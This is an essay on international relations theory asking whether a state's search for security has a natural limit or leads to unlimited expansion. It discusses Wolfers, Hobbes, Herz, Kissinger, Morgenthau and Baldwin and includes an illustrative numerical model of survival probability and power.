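# Whether the search for security has a limit or leads to unlimited expansion

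## What does a state want when it wants security?

In international relations, national security means protecting what a state already has against attack or coercion from outside. Nearly every state has things it will not give up, usually its independence and territory, which scholars call its core values. Yet governments that claimed to want only security have kept acquiring provinces, bases, allies and weapons, sometimes for generations. Some were lying, but even a sincere desire for security may have no limit, because nobody can be sure what rivals intend or what the next decade will bring. Thomas Hobbes held a version of this view in the seventeenth century, and scholars still disagree about it. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of security.

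Realists have worked hardest on this question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, they treat states as the main actors in world politics and expect them to look after their own security and interests and to struggle for power. Jackson and Sørensen's textbook chapter *Realism* describes a struggle among the great powers "for domination and security", a phrase that combines two aims that may or may not be separable.

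States have no authority above them that could protect them from one another, as courts and police protect citizens within a country. Realists call this condition anarchy, and they mean nothing more by the term. An anarchic system can be peaceful for long stretches, but a state that fears attack has to defend itself or find others willing to help.

A state that raises an army or signs an alliance to feel safer usually makes its neighbours less safe, since they cannot tell what an army is for by looking at it. They arm in turn, and the first state ends up roughly as secure as it was before, but has spent more money. This is the security dilemma, and it can arise even when neither side wants anything that belongs to the other.

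Realists disagree about how a sensible state should seek security. Defensive realists think that states are usually safest with moderate power. In their view, expansion frightens other states into resisting, and the resistance takes away more security than the expansion brought, so a great power that keeps conquering has either made a mistake or has motives besides security. Offensive realists think that great powers gain security by gaining as much power relative to their rivals as they can. They argue that intentions change, that nobody knows how much strength will be enough in twenty years, and that the strongest state has the least to fear. They therefore think that a great power risks its future security when it passes up an easy chance to expand.

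Arnold Wolfers, a Swiss-born political scientist who taught at Yale, laid out the underlying question most usefully, before either label existed. He shared the realists' low expectations of world politics but was much less willing than most of them to generalize about what all states do.

### Protecting what one has

Wolfers wrote *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952) during the Korean War, when Americans had begun to justify all sorts of things in the name of security. One of his examples is the St Lawrence Seaway, a canal scheme with a plainly economic purpose. Its supporters argued mainly that it would help defence in wartime, and some opponents replied that it would be vulnerable to attack. Wolfers suspected that the phrase "national security" let people give an attractive name to whatever policy they already favoured, and he set out to discover whether it meant anything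 definite.

The journalist Walter Lippmann defined a nation as secure to the extent that it does not have to sacrifice core values to avoid war and can, if challenged, keep them by winning one. Security in this sense concerns values a state has already acquired. A state that seeks new ones may be acting understandably, but it is not pursuing security. Wolfers (1951), in *The Pole of Power and the Pole of Indifference*, made the same point by observing that nobody would say Nazi Germany became more secure, or felt more secure, as its prospects of conquest improved.

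Security also comes in degrees, like wealth and power, and a state can seek more or less of it. Wolfers's article is still cited for distinguishing objective security, the absence of threats to acquired values, from subjective security, the absence of fear that those values will be attacked. The two can differ widely. After the First World War, the French told the League of Nations that their exceptional danger entitled them to extra guarantees. Other members replied that someone should assess the danger objectively before everyone deferred to what might be French hysteria. Weaker states are not necessarily more fearful, either. In 1952, some small and exposed countries felt safer than the United States did.

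Wolfers admitted that the objective sense of security has a defect, because nobody can measure the chance of a future attack. Hindsight sometimes shows how far a government misjudged its position, but at the time the government has only estimates, which depend on its history. He suspected that the most anxious states are those that have recently been attacked and those that enjoyed a long spell of unusual safety and then lost it. France fits the first description and the post-war United States the second. He added that how hard a state tries to become safer probably depends in part on its power and opportunity to reduce danger by itself. If strong states seek more security simply because they can, then growing stronger may increase a state's desire for security as well as help satisfy it.

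Even so, Wolfers's main hypothesis was that states would keep their security efforts to the lowest level that gives them what they consider adequate protection, which is often lower than generals and ministers would like. He reasoned that security is only the absence of an evil, a "negative value", while the efforts that produce it are a burden that people notice in taxes, conscription and forgone social benefits. His evidence was the ordinary quarrel over arms budgets, in which legislators resist military spending even when no one doubts that the weapons would make the country safer.

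The mechanism depends on who pays. Taxpayers who can vote can refuse to fund more security. An autocrat, or an empire that charges its defence to conquered subjects, feels much less of the burden, so the hypothesis applies less well in those cases. Wolfers partly concedes this when he says that nothing makes the work of democratic statesmen harder than the people's reluctance to follow them towards high and costly levels of security.

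To the objection that states have no choice about seeking security, since one that skimps on defence will not survive, he replied that survival has seldom been at stake, particularly for major powers. They worry instead about other things they want to keep, such as rank, respect, material possessions and special privileges, and the more of these a state wants to protect, the more effort it tends to put into security. *No Highway to High Purpose*, a Cold War paper from the American defence research institute RAND, makes the same point more starkly. The United States could have lowered the risk of thermonuclear attack by letting the Communists have whatever they might otherwise take by aggression. Bare physical survival might then have been easy, but Americans wanted a good deal more, including democracy at home and abroad.

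What a state seeks when it wants security therefore depends largely on which values it wants to protect, and these vary. Wolfers observed in 1952 that some states had cut back what they tried to protect. Britain showed little sign of strengthening Hong Kong, the Czechs had not fought the Soviet Union for their independence, and many West Europeans thought rearmament would destroy too much else that they valued. Other states had extended their protection, as Britain had when it claimed large and vaguely bounded "regions of special interest". Wolfers also saw that each new holding acquired for protection may itself come to need protection.

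Wolfers himself supplied the hardest case for his hypothesis. France came out of the First World War as a satisfied power, with strong reasons to preserve the peace settlement. In January 1923 it sent troops, with Belgian support, into the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, officially because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations. Wolfers saw France as a status quo state that did not feel safe enough under the status quo. Such a state can behave very much like an imperialist one, and he warned against the self-righteous assumption that countries that want to keep things as they are must be peace-loving. The episode also fits his remark about opportunity, since the peace treaty had largely disarmed Germany and the occupation seemed to carry little risk.

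It fits less well with another of his claims, that no country seems ever to have started a preventive war for security, with the doubtful exception of Hitler's attacks. That claim is hard to accept, because many historians think fear of Russia's growing army helped push German leaders into war in 1914, and Thucydides thought fear of Athens drove Sparta to war. The claim matters because it is his best evidence that states limit what they will sacrifice for safety. Without it he still has the budget debates, which show that states economise in peacetime but are weaker evidence of what frightened states will do.

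### Why the sky is not the limit

Wolfers gave two reasons to think that a policy maker can aim for too much security, even though insecurity is bad.

One limit is diminishing returns. Each addition to security requires giving up something else of value, and past a certain point the addition is no longer worth the sacrifice. A first line of border forts may save a country, but a fifth may add very little protection and still need garrisons. That point exists even though people in the same government will disagree about where it is. Only a country capable of dominating the world could have absolute security, and even then, he thought, the insecurities and fears would be "internalized" and probably magnified. He didn't explain the remark, but presumably he meant that a world ruler has turned its foreign enemies into subjects, and must now fear revolt, secession and civil war on a scale no ordinary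 state faces.

The remark reads like a reply to James Burnham, whose book *The Struggle for the World* had appeared in 1947. According to Wolfers, Burnham held that the atomic age allows no security short of world empire, that only the United States and the Soviet Union were candidates for one, and that at least one of them must be destroyed in settling which would rule. If world empire only replaces external threats with internal ones, Burnham's argument fails because empire would not provide security either. But a single sentence cannot establish that, and rebels might well be less dangerous to an empire than a rival with nuclear weapons.

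The other reason is that a defensive build-up can provoke other states. "Power of resistance" looks much like "power of aggression", so they may take the build-up for a threat and cancel it out with one of their own. Wolfers took this idea from the political scientist John Herz, who had named the security dilemma and thought that self-preservation alone could produce competition for ever more power. Wolfers was less pessimistic than Herz about escaping the dilemma, a position close to what was later called defensive realism. He thought a state can in practice convince others that it will not use its strength to attack, chiefly by keeping its target moderate and never putting itself where it must raise that target suddenly.

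How well that works depends on the opponent. Wolfers imagined states ranked by how inclined they are to attack. At one end are states that will attack whenever they expect to succeed, and only superior strength protects against them. At the other end are states that would not attack however good the opportunity, and arming against them creates a danger where there was none. In 1952 Canadians could place the United States at the peaceful end with some confidence, and Americans were just as confident that the Soviet Union belonged at or near the dangerous end. Most opponents that cause serious worry lie in between, though nearer the dangerous end, so he recommended arming while also trying to remove the other side's reasons for attacking. He acknowledged that the two efforts can undercut each other.

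Wolfers also acknowledged that a government can never know for certain which sort of opponent it has, and he did not blame statesmen for assuming the worse. An offensive realist would reply that if wrongly distrusting a neighbour wastes money but wrongly trusting one means losing independence, cautious leaders will treat doubtful neighbours as dangerous, and moderation will seem too risky. Wolfers's partial answer was that arming against a harmless neighbour can also make a state less safe, because it may turn that neighbour into an enemy. He gave no rule for weighing the two risks, and there is probably no general one.

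### How much danger, and how much concern

States differ in how much security they demand. Wolfers placed them on a range from states that are completely indifferent to security, or rely wholly on non-military means, to states that insist on absolute security, or rely wholly on coercive power. Most fall somewhere between these extremes, and their position may change.

Some states do not belong on the line at all, because their leaders think security of any degree is too small a goal and accept greater danger for the sake of new acquisitions. Wolfers described both "mad Caesars", who want conquest and glory at any price, and idealistic statesmen who would plunge their country into war to liberate enslaved peoples or spread some other benefit of their ideology. These cases can mislead anyone asking whether the search for security has a limit. Alexander the Great's marches are poor evidence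 about what fear does to a state, because fear probably did not motivate him. Conquerors also have every reason to say they are afraid, so an unknown number of the rulers recorded as seeking security wanted conquest. Wolfers wrote that very high demands for security make others suspect a more aggressive aim.

Wolfers's 1951 article uses a related scale for the part that power plays in a state's policy. At the pole of power, every state is an enemy unless it is an ally, all are in equal danger, and each must therefore seek as much power as it can get. Wolfers treated this as an extreme, though many realists write as though it were the normal state of the world. At the pole of indifference, states neither fear one another nor want what the others have, and power plays little part in their dealings. A state's position between the poles depends on the danger it faces and on its goals. Wolfers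 distinguished self-preservation, or keeping what one has, from self-extension, or getting what one lacks, and from self-abnegation, which puts some wider cause above the national interest. Self-extension nearly always requires more power, so the states that seek it tend to begin the competition, and states that want only to preserve themselves have to respond.

Wolfers disagrees with Herz here. If Wolfers is right, a world of only self-preserving states would drift towards indifference, and endless competition requires at least one greedy state, or the belief that one exists. For support, he cited the sociologist Max Weber, who had observed that great powers are often expansive but "not necessarily and not always". He also cited William Fox, an American political scientist who had distinguished seeking enough power not to be coerced from seeking power to coerce others. Fox thought it at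 least conceivable that all states could become more secure at the same time.

Wolfers used "state" as an abbreviation for the statesmen, legislators, lobbyists and ordinary citizens who act in its name with varying influence. These people may want different amounts of security, so the amount a state seeks can change with an election or a coup even when the danger outside stays the same.

A decade later, Wolfers (1962) used an analogy in *Discord and Collaboration* to show when such differences matter. If a house is on fire, nearly everyone inside will run for the exits, whatever their temperaments, and an observer needs no psychology to explain it. If the house is merely overheated, one person rushes to open a window, another complains loudly, and a third does not mind. An observer has to know these people individually to predict what they will do, and needs to know more about them when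 the heat is milder.

An argument for unlimited expansion has to assume that states are always in a burning house, where every great power will grasp at any added safety, whatever its character. Wolfers thought major powers had seldom been in that position. The comparison is weakest on timing. People in a warm room can wait until they see smoke and then leave, but a state that waits until the danger is unmistakable may find that it needed ten years to prepare. At the Versailles peace conference, the British offered France short-term guarantees, and the French objected that Germany would not become dangerous again for about a decade. Germany did become dangerous, and Wolfers credited the French with the better foresight.

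### Possessions and surroundings

*Discord and Collaboration* also contains its most widely used distinction, between possession goals and milieu goals. Tocci (2008) quotes the passage at length in *Who Is a Normative Foreign Policy Actor?*, a study of the foreign policies of the European Union and four large states. A state with a possession goal wants to gain or keep a particular thing, such as territory, a seat on the United Nations Security Council or a tariff preference. These are in limited supply, so states compete for them. A state with a milieu goal wants to shape conditions beyond its borders, for instance by promoting peace or international law, and does not try to keep anything for itself alone.

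Each possession goal has a limit, even though such goals sound greedier. A state that wants a province has met that goal once it gets the province. Its goals become open-ended only if each province it gains makes it want another.

Milieu goals are never completed in this way, because a condition such as peace has to be maintained. Tocci's definition requires that states pursue milieu goals consistently over time, and not only when doing so serves an immediate possession goal. These goals also have no natural geographical limit, since "beyond national boundaries" can mean a neighboring country or one on the other side of the world.

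*A World of Our Making*, Ikenberry's essay on American strategy from the time of the 2011 Arab uprisings, contrasts two kinds of strategy. A positional strategy aims to reduce the power of a specific challenger, such as Nazi Germany, Imperial Japan, the Soviet bloc or perhaps, in the future, a greater China. A milieu-oriented strategy aims to make the whole international environment congenial. A positional strategy can end, as it did when Japan surrendered and when the Soviet bloc dissolved. Ikenberry recommends the milieu-oriented strategy because threats have become diffuse and nobody knows which will matter. He names climate change, nuclear proliferation, terrorism, energy supply and pandemics, and argues that more and more of what happens inside other countries affects the safety of Americans. This is a reasonable case for cooperation, but it also describes a security policy whose list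 of threats could always grow.

Still, a goal without an end need not lead to expansion in the ordinary sense. If two neighbours both want a peaceful region, each one's success helps the other, which cannot happen when both want the same province. Much depends on the method. Tocci distinguishes states that promote international rules that also bind them from those that impose rules on others while staying free to break them, and she calls the second type imperial. She also notes that a war fought in the name of democracy can hide a desire for energy supplies or regional control. A state can pursue a milieu goal through treaties indefinitely without taking anything from anyone, but if it uses garrisons, it will need possessions where it can station them.

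A state seeking security wants to protect what it has, which can be a short, fixed list of possessions. To be secure, though, it needs everyone outside to be either unwilling or unable to attack. A government can therefore truthfully say that it wants nothing it does not already have, and still find no border or date at which it can stop seeking security. This may be why people disagree so stubbornly about whether the search for security has a limit.

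### Three reasons to stop

Even so, most states stop expanding at some point. France left the Ruhr in August 1925, two and a half years after marching in. The withdrawal alone does not show what kind of limit France had reached.

A state may be sated, meaning that it has as much security as it wants and would not take more even if it could do so without giving anything up. Satiation is the only limit that comes from the desire for security itself. The states closest to it are those Wolfers described as finding the dangers they face normal and in line with their modest expectations.

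Perhaps more often, a state wants more security but judges the drawbacks of pursuing it too great. Each further effort may add less security than the last, or the government may expect other states to respond with countermeasures. Wolfers expected most states to aim for "adequate protection" because security efforts are a burden, so it is unclear whether they would still consider the same level adequate without that burden.

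A state may also face an external limit, when it wants more security and is willing to make sacrifices for it, but other states or geography stop it.

France was probably not sated in 1924 and 1925. It left the Ruhr still fearing Germany, two months before the Locarno conference produced a guarantee of its eastern border. The franc had fallen sharply early in 1924, which suggests that cost was a limit, and British and American pressure had helped persuade France to accept a new reparations plan, which suggests an external limit. Sated states and states held back by either limit may look equally peaceful until circumstances change. A sated state stays where it is even if its rival collapses or conquest becomes easy. A state limited by cost moves again once the cost falls, and one limited from outside moves once the obstacle is gone.

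## Why might a fearful state never have enough power?

A satisfied state stops expanding voluntarily, but according to an old argument, no state is ever satisfied. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government would keep seeking power even if most of them had modest tastes. Later writers applied his argument to states under anarchy.

### Modest people who cannot stay modest

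In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that everyone has a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. Some people hope for greater pleasures, he says, but even a man who would be content with moderate power keeps seeking more, because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. The desire therefore doesn't require greed, although people often quote the passage as a remark about it. People also want to be sure of enjoying things in the future, so a farmer with enough grain for this winter still wants to secure enough for the next one, and for each winter after that.

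The thirteenth chapter adds the danger from other people. Hobbes thinks people are roughly equal in their ability to kill each other, since the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining forces with others. Anyone who plants a good field can therefore expect a group to come and take it, and perhaps kill him. The invaders then face the same danger from others who want the field. Hobbes calls the resulting distrust "diffidence". He thinks the most reasonable response is "anticipation", or mastering as many other people as possible before they become dangerous.

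Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that people who would gladly live "within modest bounds" cannot do so for long, because others enjoy conquest and pursue it "farther than their security requires". A man who only defends himself will one day face a conqueror who has absorbed everyone else, so he has to expand too.

That last quotation implies that security requires only a limited amount of power. Hobbes says a man may go on mastering others until he sees "no other power great enough to endanger him". Individuals never reach that point, since a few conspirators can kill the strongest man in his sleep. But states are much less equal in strength than people are, and they don't sleep, so a very strong state could conceivably reach it.

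Hobbes was cautious about extending the argument to states. He compared kings to gladiators, with weapons pointed and eyes fixed on one another, and mentioned their frontier forts and spies. But he added that this posture does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government, because it protects the industry of the kings' subjects. If he was right, a king has less reason than a lone individual to risk everything by striking first.

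### Competition without an aggressor

Hobbes's explanation relied partly on people who enjoy conquest. The political scientist John Herz, whose security dilemma Wolfers borrowed, tried to explain the pursuit of power without them. According to *John H. Herz* (Stirk 2005), he owed part of the idea to the Italian historian Guglielmo Ferrero, who regarded power as an expression of fear. Herz wrote in 1942 that the growing interdependence of nations had disappointed the internationalists and set the powers struggling "to dominate the world in order to be secure from the world".

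Herz (1950) argued in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* that the security dilemma had arisen wherever groups lived side by side without a higher authority, and that the Cold War was only its extreme form. Because such groups can never feel entirely safe, they keep competing for power.

In *Political Realism and Political Idealism* (1951), Herz attributed the competition for power to "the mere instinct of self-preservation", a phrase that Wolfers quoted. Stirk explains that Herz traced the fear to uncertainty about others' intentions and denied assuming that everyone wants to dominate.

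Herz favoured collective security, in which states recognise one another's right to exist and agree on a legal definition of aggression. He did not conclude that states ought to expand. The offensive realist John Mearsheimer later read him as showing that states survive best by gaining power at others' expense, but Stirk considers this a misrepresentation. Herz had described a circle in which everyone acquires arms and nobody becomes safe, which is not by itself a reason for unlimited acquisition.

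### The argument in four premises

Relative power means power compared with that of other states. With that term, the full argument looks like this:

1. Other states can attack.
2. No state can know what the others intend, and their intentions may change.
3. More relative power always raises a state's chance of survival.
4. Survival outranks every other value.

It follows that a state should take every increase in relative power it can get, whatever it has to give up, until no other state could endanger it.

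The conclusion needs all four premises. A state that nobody could attack would not need protection, however hostile its neighbours were. A state that knew its neighbours would stay friendly could live beside a much stronger one, as Canada does. If extra power sometimes made a state less likely to survive, it would have reason to refuse that power. And if survival were only one value among several, a state could choose to spend money on schools rather than on gaining another province, even if the province would make it slightly safer.

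The possibility of attack is the least controversial premise, although some states have been more exposed to it than others. Herz later wrote that the modern state had depended on a "hard shell", a defended frontier that kept other armies out, and that nuclear weapons had changed this. No great power can now reliably keep missiles out, which supports the premise. But missiles can also pass over a buffer province, so conquering one adds less to a state's safety than it once did.

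There is also good evidence that states are uncertain about each other's intentions. In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, in the name of national self-determination, a principle the Western powers themselves accepted. Henry Kissinger, in *A World Restored* (1957), thought this helped make them indecisive, and that Hitler's aim of dominion became clear only when he annexed Bohemia and Moravia in 1939. But a government can have useful evidence without being certain. Herz's first book, published in 1938, had already contrasted Hitler's peace speeches with the doctrine of *Mein Kampf*. The argument for unlimited acquisition depends on a government acting on any doubt, however small, which makes sense only if survival outranks everything else.

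### When more power makes a state less safe

Extra power affects both a state's chance of losing a war and its chance of having to fight one. Suppose a state has a one-in-five chance of being attacked in the next decade and would lose half of such wars, so its risk of conquest is 10 per cent. It then doubles its army and would lose only three wars in ten, but the larger army alarms its neighbours, and the chance of an attack rises to two in five. Its risk of conquest is now 12 per cent, higher than before it expanded its army.

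In this example, the build-up would have made the state safer if the chance of attack had stayed below one in three. If the larger army had deterred the neighbours, it would have made an attack both less likely and less dangerous. Whether more power brings more safety depends on how other states respond, so the premise that it always does is false.

If, as Herz argued, one group's arms compel the others to prepare for the worst, the first group may gain nothing from arming. But the others might have armed anyway, in which case restraint would have left the first group behind. Only some rivals would do so, and a government often has to guess whether it faces one of them. William Fox observed, in a passage that Wolfers quoted, that even a government that seeks no gains may start a conflict once its leaders feel sure that an opponent has long been exploiting their reluctance to fight. A state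 that takes one small advantage after another from such a neighbour could be safe for years and then suddenly be attacked.

A defender of the premise can say that when neighbours respond by forming an alliance, the state's *relative* power has not really grown. This defence works in many cases, but it removes most of the premise's practical content. The advice becomes "acquire whatever will leave you stronger after everyone has reacted", and a government following it might well decide to leave the province alone.

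### What states will risk their survival for

The premise that survival outranks everything else implies an unlimited search for security only if no benefit, however large, can compensate for the slightest loss of safety. It is not enough for a state to value survival more than any other single thing. Most people value their lives more than a newspaper and still cross a busy road to buy one. If a state accepts similar trade-offs, diminishing returns will end the search at some point, as Wolfers expected.

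States do not seek power without limit. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. After the Cold War most European governments cut their forces and spent the savings at home, though they had no guarantee that Russia would remain weak. In August 1990 East Germany's parliament voted to end its own state by joining the Federal Republic, because its citizens expected to live better that way. The argument that a fearful state can never have enough power is persuasive partly because it treats the state's survival and its people's survival as if they were the same.

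Other states take risks for the sake of pride. Kissinger maintained that no power will accept a settlement, however secure, that seems to deny its vision of itself. In the negotiations after Napoleon's defeat, he wrote, no consideration of balance could have induced Britain to surrender its maritime rights or Austria its position in Germany. Individuals also take risks for pride. Hobbes listed reputation as a separate cause of quarrel and noted that men use violence over "a word, a smile, a different opinion", which suggests that they don't always put survival first. He also thought that love of ease leads people to give up the protection they might have gained by their own effort and rely on a ruler instead.

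A state must survive to enjoy anything else, which is a good reason to care a great deal about large risks. But this does not show that a state should sacrifice everything to reduce a risk from one in a thousand to one in two thousand, particularly when the sacrifice is certain and the risk is an estimate.

The premise becomes more plausible in a crisis, or when leaders believe they are always in one. Kissinger observed in a later essay on the two superpowers that in a bipolar world a gain for one side looks like an absolute loss for the other, and that "Every issue seems to involve a question of survival." Leaders who see the world this way may apply the strict ranking to a quarrel over a minor ally. They would be following the argument correctly, but from a mistaken belief about what was at stake.

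### The power that nothing can reassure

Some states do behave as if all four premises were true. Kissinger described such states in *A World Restored*, a study of how Metternich of Austria and Castlereagh of Britain rebuilt the European order after Napoleon. He called a state "revolutionary" if it found the whole international order oppressive, and he allowed that its motives might be defensive and its fears sincere. Every sovereign state feels threatened to some extent, he wrote, but "nothing can reassure" a revolutionary power, which regards only the neutralization of its opponent as a sufficient guarantee.

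Kissinger concluded that one state's absolute security means absolute insecurity for all the others. A state that wants to be safe from its neighbour whatever the neighbour may some day decide cannot rely on treaties or present goodwill, since the neighbour could change its mind. It has to make the neighbour incapable of doing harm. But a country that cannot hurt an invader cannot keep one out either, so the neighbour now depends entirely on the first state's good intentions, which it cannot be sure of. At most one state can have this kind of security. Kissinger therefore thought that no settlement the others freely accepted could provide it, and that a state could get it only by conquest.

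This reasoning applies to absolute security and does not rule out partial security for everyone. Mountains, fortifications or a wide strip of sea can make two countries harder to attack at the same time. Kissinger favored this kind of partial security, writing that a stable order rests on the relative security, and therefore the relative insecurity, of its members. Each is a little dissatisfied, but none enough to overturn the arrangement. By his account, the settlement reached at the Congress of Vienna in 1814 and 1815 lasted almost exactly a century.

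Kissinger did not think the great powers of 1815 were sated, though. Any power that could achieve all its wishes, he wrote, would strive for absolute security. If so, these powers stopped where they did because the others would have resisted anything more, or because they valued the settlement above the extra safety. On this view, even the most contented states want security without limit. Kissinger makes this large claim about human motives only in passing, and the budget debates Wolfers cites count against it.

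Victors can also start to behave like revolutionary powers. Kissinger argued that when they try to keep a defeated enemy permanently weak, they give up any chance that it will accept the peace, and then have to maintain the peace by force. He thought the settlement of 1919 had this effect. The French in the Ruhr were trying to preserve the postwar order, but their methods gave Germans more reason to want to overthrow it.

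A power that nothing can reassure is hard to recognise in time. A government that has refused three concessions might have accepted a fourth, so others may wrongly conclude that nothing would reassure it. Kissinger warned that defenders of the existing order usually make the opposite mistake and treat a revolutionary power's demands as a bargaining position.

### Fear or the lust for power

Hans Morgenthau, one of the most influential realists in America, offered a rival explanation. In *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946), he distinguished selfishness, by which he meant the effort to stay alive and get food and shelter, from the *animus dominandi*, or desire to dominate. That desire concerns a person's position among others once survival is secure. People can get enough food and shelter to satisfy their selfishness, but he thought the desire to dominate would end only if nobody were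 left to subdue.

Mollov (1998), in *Power and Spirituality in the Thought of Hans J. Morgenthau*, used Morgenthau's classroom lectures to explain why the desire for power is so hard to satisfy. Morgenthau told his students in 1952 that man "aspires beyond himself" and tries to escape his natural limits through religion, love and power. Death is the most final of those limits, and conquest cannot remove it. Morgenthau thought Napoleon had come closest to an absolute ambition for power, and that the same man might have become a great mystic or a Don Juan. Rösch, in *Pouvoir, Puissance, and Politics*, likewise rejects the view that Morgenthau's drive for power is only a Hobbesian means of self-preservation.

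Morgenthau acknowledged a large debt to the American Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, and as Mollov notes, Kenneth Waltz grouped the two together because both traced international conflict to human nature. Niebuhr gave fear a larger role than Morgenthau did. In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), he wrote that people can foresee danger and seek power for protection, but he also thought that the will to live readily turns into a desire for power and glory. In his account, people may begin seeking power out of fear and can continue out of pride after the danger has passed.

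Neither explanation easily accounts for the fact that most states are not expanding. Human nature and anarchy are present everywhere, so neither alone can explain why Sweden fought for an empire in the seventeenth century and has stayed out of wars of conquest since the early nineteenth.

Fear and a lust for power should lead a state to act differently once it becomes safer. Hobbes wrote that kings who have secured their power at home and abroad acquire a new desire, which in some is for fame from new conquest and in others for ease, pleasure or flattery. A frightened state should relax when its chief rival disarms or a reliable ally guarantees its border, even if conquest has become easier, while a state that wants to dominate should use the opportunity. The frightened state should also direct its efforts towards dangerous neighbours and strategic ground, whereas a state that lusts for power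 can satisfy that desire by subduing people who threaten nobody.

The test works only if the person who blames fear says beforehand what would reassure the state. Otherwise fear can explain every conquest, since any harmless victim might have become dangerous in fifty years. A state that rejects a safe settlement does not necessarily want power for its own sake. It may be defending its idea of itself, as Britain and Austria were.

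Napoleon, Morgenthau's own example, shows how hard it can be to tell fear from a desire for dominion. In November 1813, after his defeat at Leipzig, the allies offered to leave France the frontiers of the Rhine, the Alps and the Pyrenees, which was more than its kings had held. He answered evasively, and by the time he accepted in December, they had moved on to harsher terms. This suggests he wanted dominion more than safety, although historians disagree about whether the offer was sincere. But Metternich recorded a conversation from that June in which Napoleon said that hereditary monarchs could lose twenty battles and keep their thrones, but that he, a soldier who had risen by his victories, could not. If the account is accurate, Napoleon was afraid of losing his hold on the French, and the Rhine frontier would have done little to prevent that.

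## Is there an amount of power at which security is enough?

The argument that a fearful state can never have enough power ranked survival above everything else. In *The concept of security*, the American political scientist David Baldwin (1997) compared this way of valuing security with two others. He thought that most of the people then "redefining" security had never said what it was. He adapted Wolfers's definition, replacing the absence of threats to acquired values with a low probability of damage to them. By this definition, a building code makes the people inside a building more secure even though it does nothing to prevent earthquakes.

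A probability can always be lower, so anyone who wants security in this sense has to decide how low is low enough. Some people reject any such threshold, including the American general Jacob Devers, whom Baldwin quotes as saying that "We cannot have partial security" and that a country only half secure is not secure at all. A government that agreed with Devers would have no reason to stop short of perfect safety, which no policy can provide.

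### Three ways to value safety

The first approach Baldwin describes treats security as the prime value. Hobbes thought life without it would be miserable, and many later writers concluded that it must come before everything else. Baldwin objects that the same reasoning would also put breathable air, drinking water, salt and food first. People need a minimum of each, but they don't spend their lives accumulating more. He adds that prehistoric people may have lived in caves for safety, but each time they came out to look for food, they gave up some safety for something they wanted more.

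On the core value approach, security is one of several important values that come before all the rest. This is more modest but has a similar defect, because if core values always come first, a state never has a reason to spend anything on other values. A natural fix is to say that a core value can be satisfied, so that once the state is safe enough, it can spend money on schools and roads. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of neorealism, seems to have meant something like this when he wrote that states can pursue other goals only once their survival is assured. Baldwin replies that nobody can completely assure survival, so Waltz still has to say how much assurance is enough.

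Baldwin prefers the marginal value approach, which asks what a little more security is worth to a state. The answer depends on how much security the state already has, just as a glass of water is worth a great deal to someone stranded in a desert but nothing to someone drowning in a lake. A sensible government keeps buying security only while this does more good than spending the same money elsewhere.

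These approaches correspond roughly to three instructions a government could follow: make survival as likely as possible, make it likely enough and then stop, or weigh it against everything else. The second sets a security threshold, a level of safety above which more safety has no value. Its best-known precursor comes from finance. In *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952), the economist A. D. Roy suggested that investors care less about average returns than about avoiding disaster. He argued that they should decide how large a loss would ruin them and choose the assets least likely to lose that much.

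Roy's rule limits what counts as disaster but not how hard an investor should try to avoid it, since under the rule a smaller chance of disaster is always better. Three years later another economist, Lester Telser, added a limit on that effort by letting investors accept a fixed chance of disaster and then seek the highest return. A state can also choose what counts as disaster and how much risk of it to accept. It can limit its core values to independence and its present territory and still want unlimited assurance of keeping them.

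### An illustrative model

A small model makes the difference easier to see. Its numbers are invented and describe no real country.

Suppose a state with power *r* has a probability of 1 − exp(−0.1*r*) of surviving one dangerous period. A state with no power is certain to fall, and each additional seven units or so halves the probability of falling. More power always improves the state's chances, but each added unit improves them less than the one before.

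A state that wants a 95 per cent chance of survival needs about 30 units of power. It is then satiated in the strict sense, so it stops seeking power and would not accept a thirty-first unit even as a gift.

A state that wants the highest possible chance of being secure never stops seeking power. Going from 30 units of power to 60 cuts its danger from one in 20 to about one in 400, and the next 30 units cut it to roughly one in 8,000. That last improvement is tiny, but the state has no other goal to weigh against it, so it still seeks the extra power.

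The third state weighs survival against cost. Suppose survival is worth 1,000 to it and each unit of power costs 1. Its best choice is about 46 units, which leaves a 1 per cent danger. One more unit would remove about a tenth of that danger, or one chance in a thousand of losing something worth 1,000. That reduction is worth about 1, the same as the unit's cost. In general, if survival is worth *V*, the best amount is ten times the natural logarithm of 0.1*V*.

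Because logarithms grow very slowly, raising the value of survival from 1,000 to 1,000,000 increases the best amount of power only to about 115 units, two and a half times what it was before. People who defend ranking survival above all else often point out, rightly, how terrible it would be for a country to be destroyed, but a state that places an enormous finite value on survival still has reason to stop somewhere.

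Unlike the threshold state, the state that values survival at 1,000 stops because of the price of power. If the price fell from 1 to a tenth, it would go on to 69 units, and if power were free it would never stop. Robert Gilpin's theory of why expansion ends centres on this kind of cost limit. Baldwin explains why such a limit makes sense for security by comparing states with firms. A firm always wants more profit, because profit is what remains after it has paid its costs. The costs of security have not already been subtracted in this way, so a state can reasonably turn down more of it. Baldwin concludes that a theory in which states always seek more security would be "seriously misleading".

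However, his argument from diminishing returns depends on how much each added unit of power reduces the danger of conquest. A cut from 2 per cent to 1 per cent prevents as much loss, on average, as a cut from 52 per cent to 51. Each percentage point is therefore worth the same in the model, but each added unit of power removes fewer points than the last. Real defences may not follow this pattern. Half a wall may be almost useless, and the last few regiments may turn an even war into a certain victory. Where power brings increasing returns, weighing its benefits against its drawbacks can lead a state to take a great deal of it.

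A state with a strict 95 per cent threshold for security would spend almost anything to go from 94.9 to 95 per cent and nothing to go from 95 to 99, which few governments would defend. When officials name a level of force that is "enough", they have usually considered what they can afford, so many apparent thresholds are probably trade-offs between security and cost. These thresholds are less firm than they look, because a government that becomes richer may decide it needs more.

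### The same danger every year

A state faces more than one dangerous period. Baldwin includes the time period among the things anyone discussing security should specify. His example is a householder who may be safest this week with a high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun, but who might do better in the long run to befriend the neighbours.

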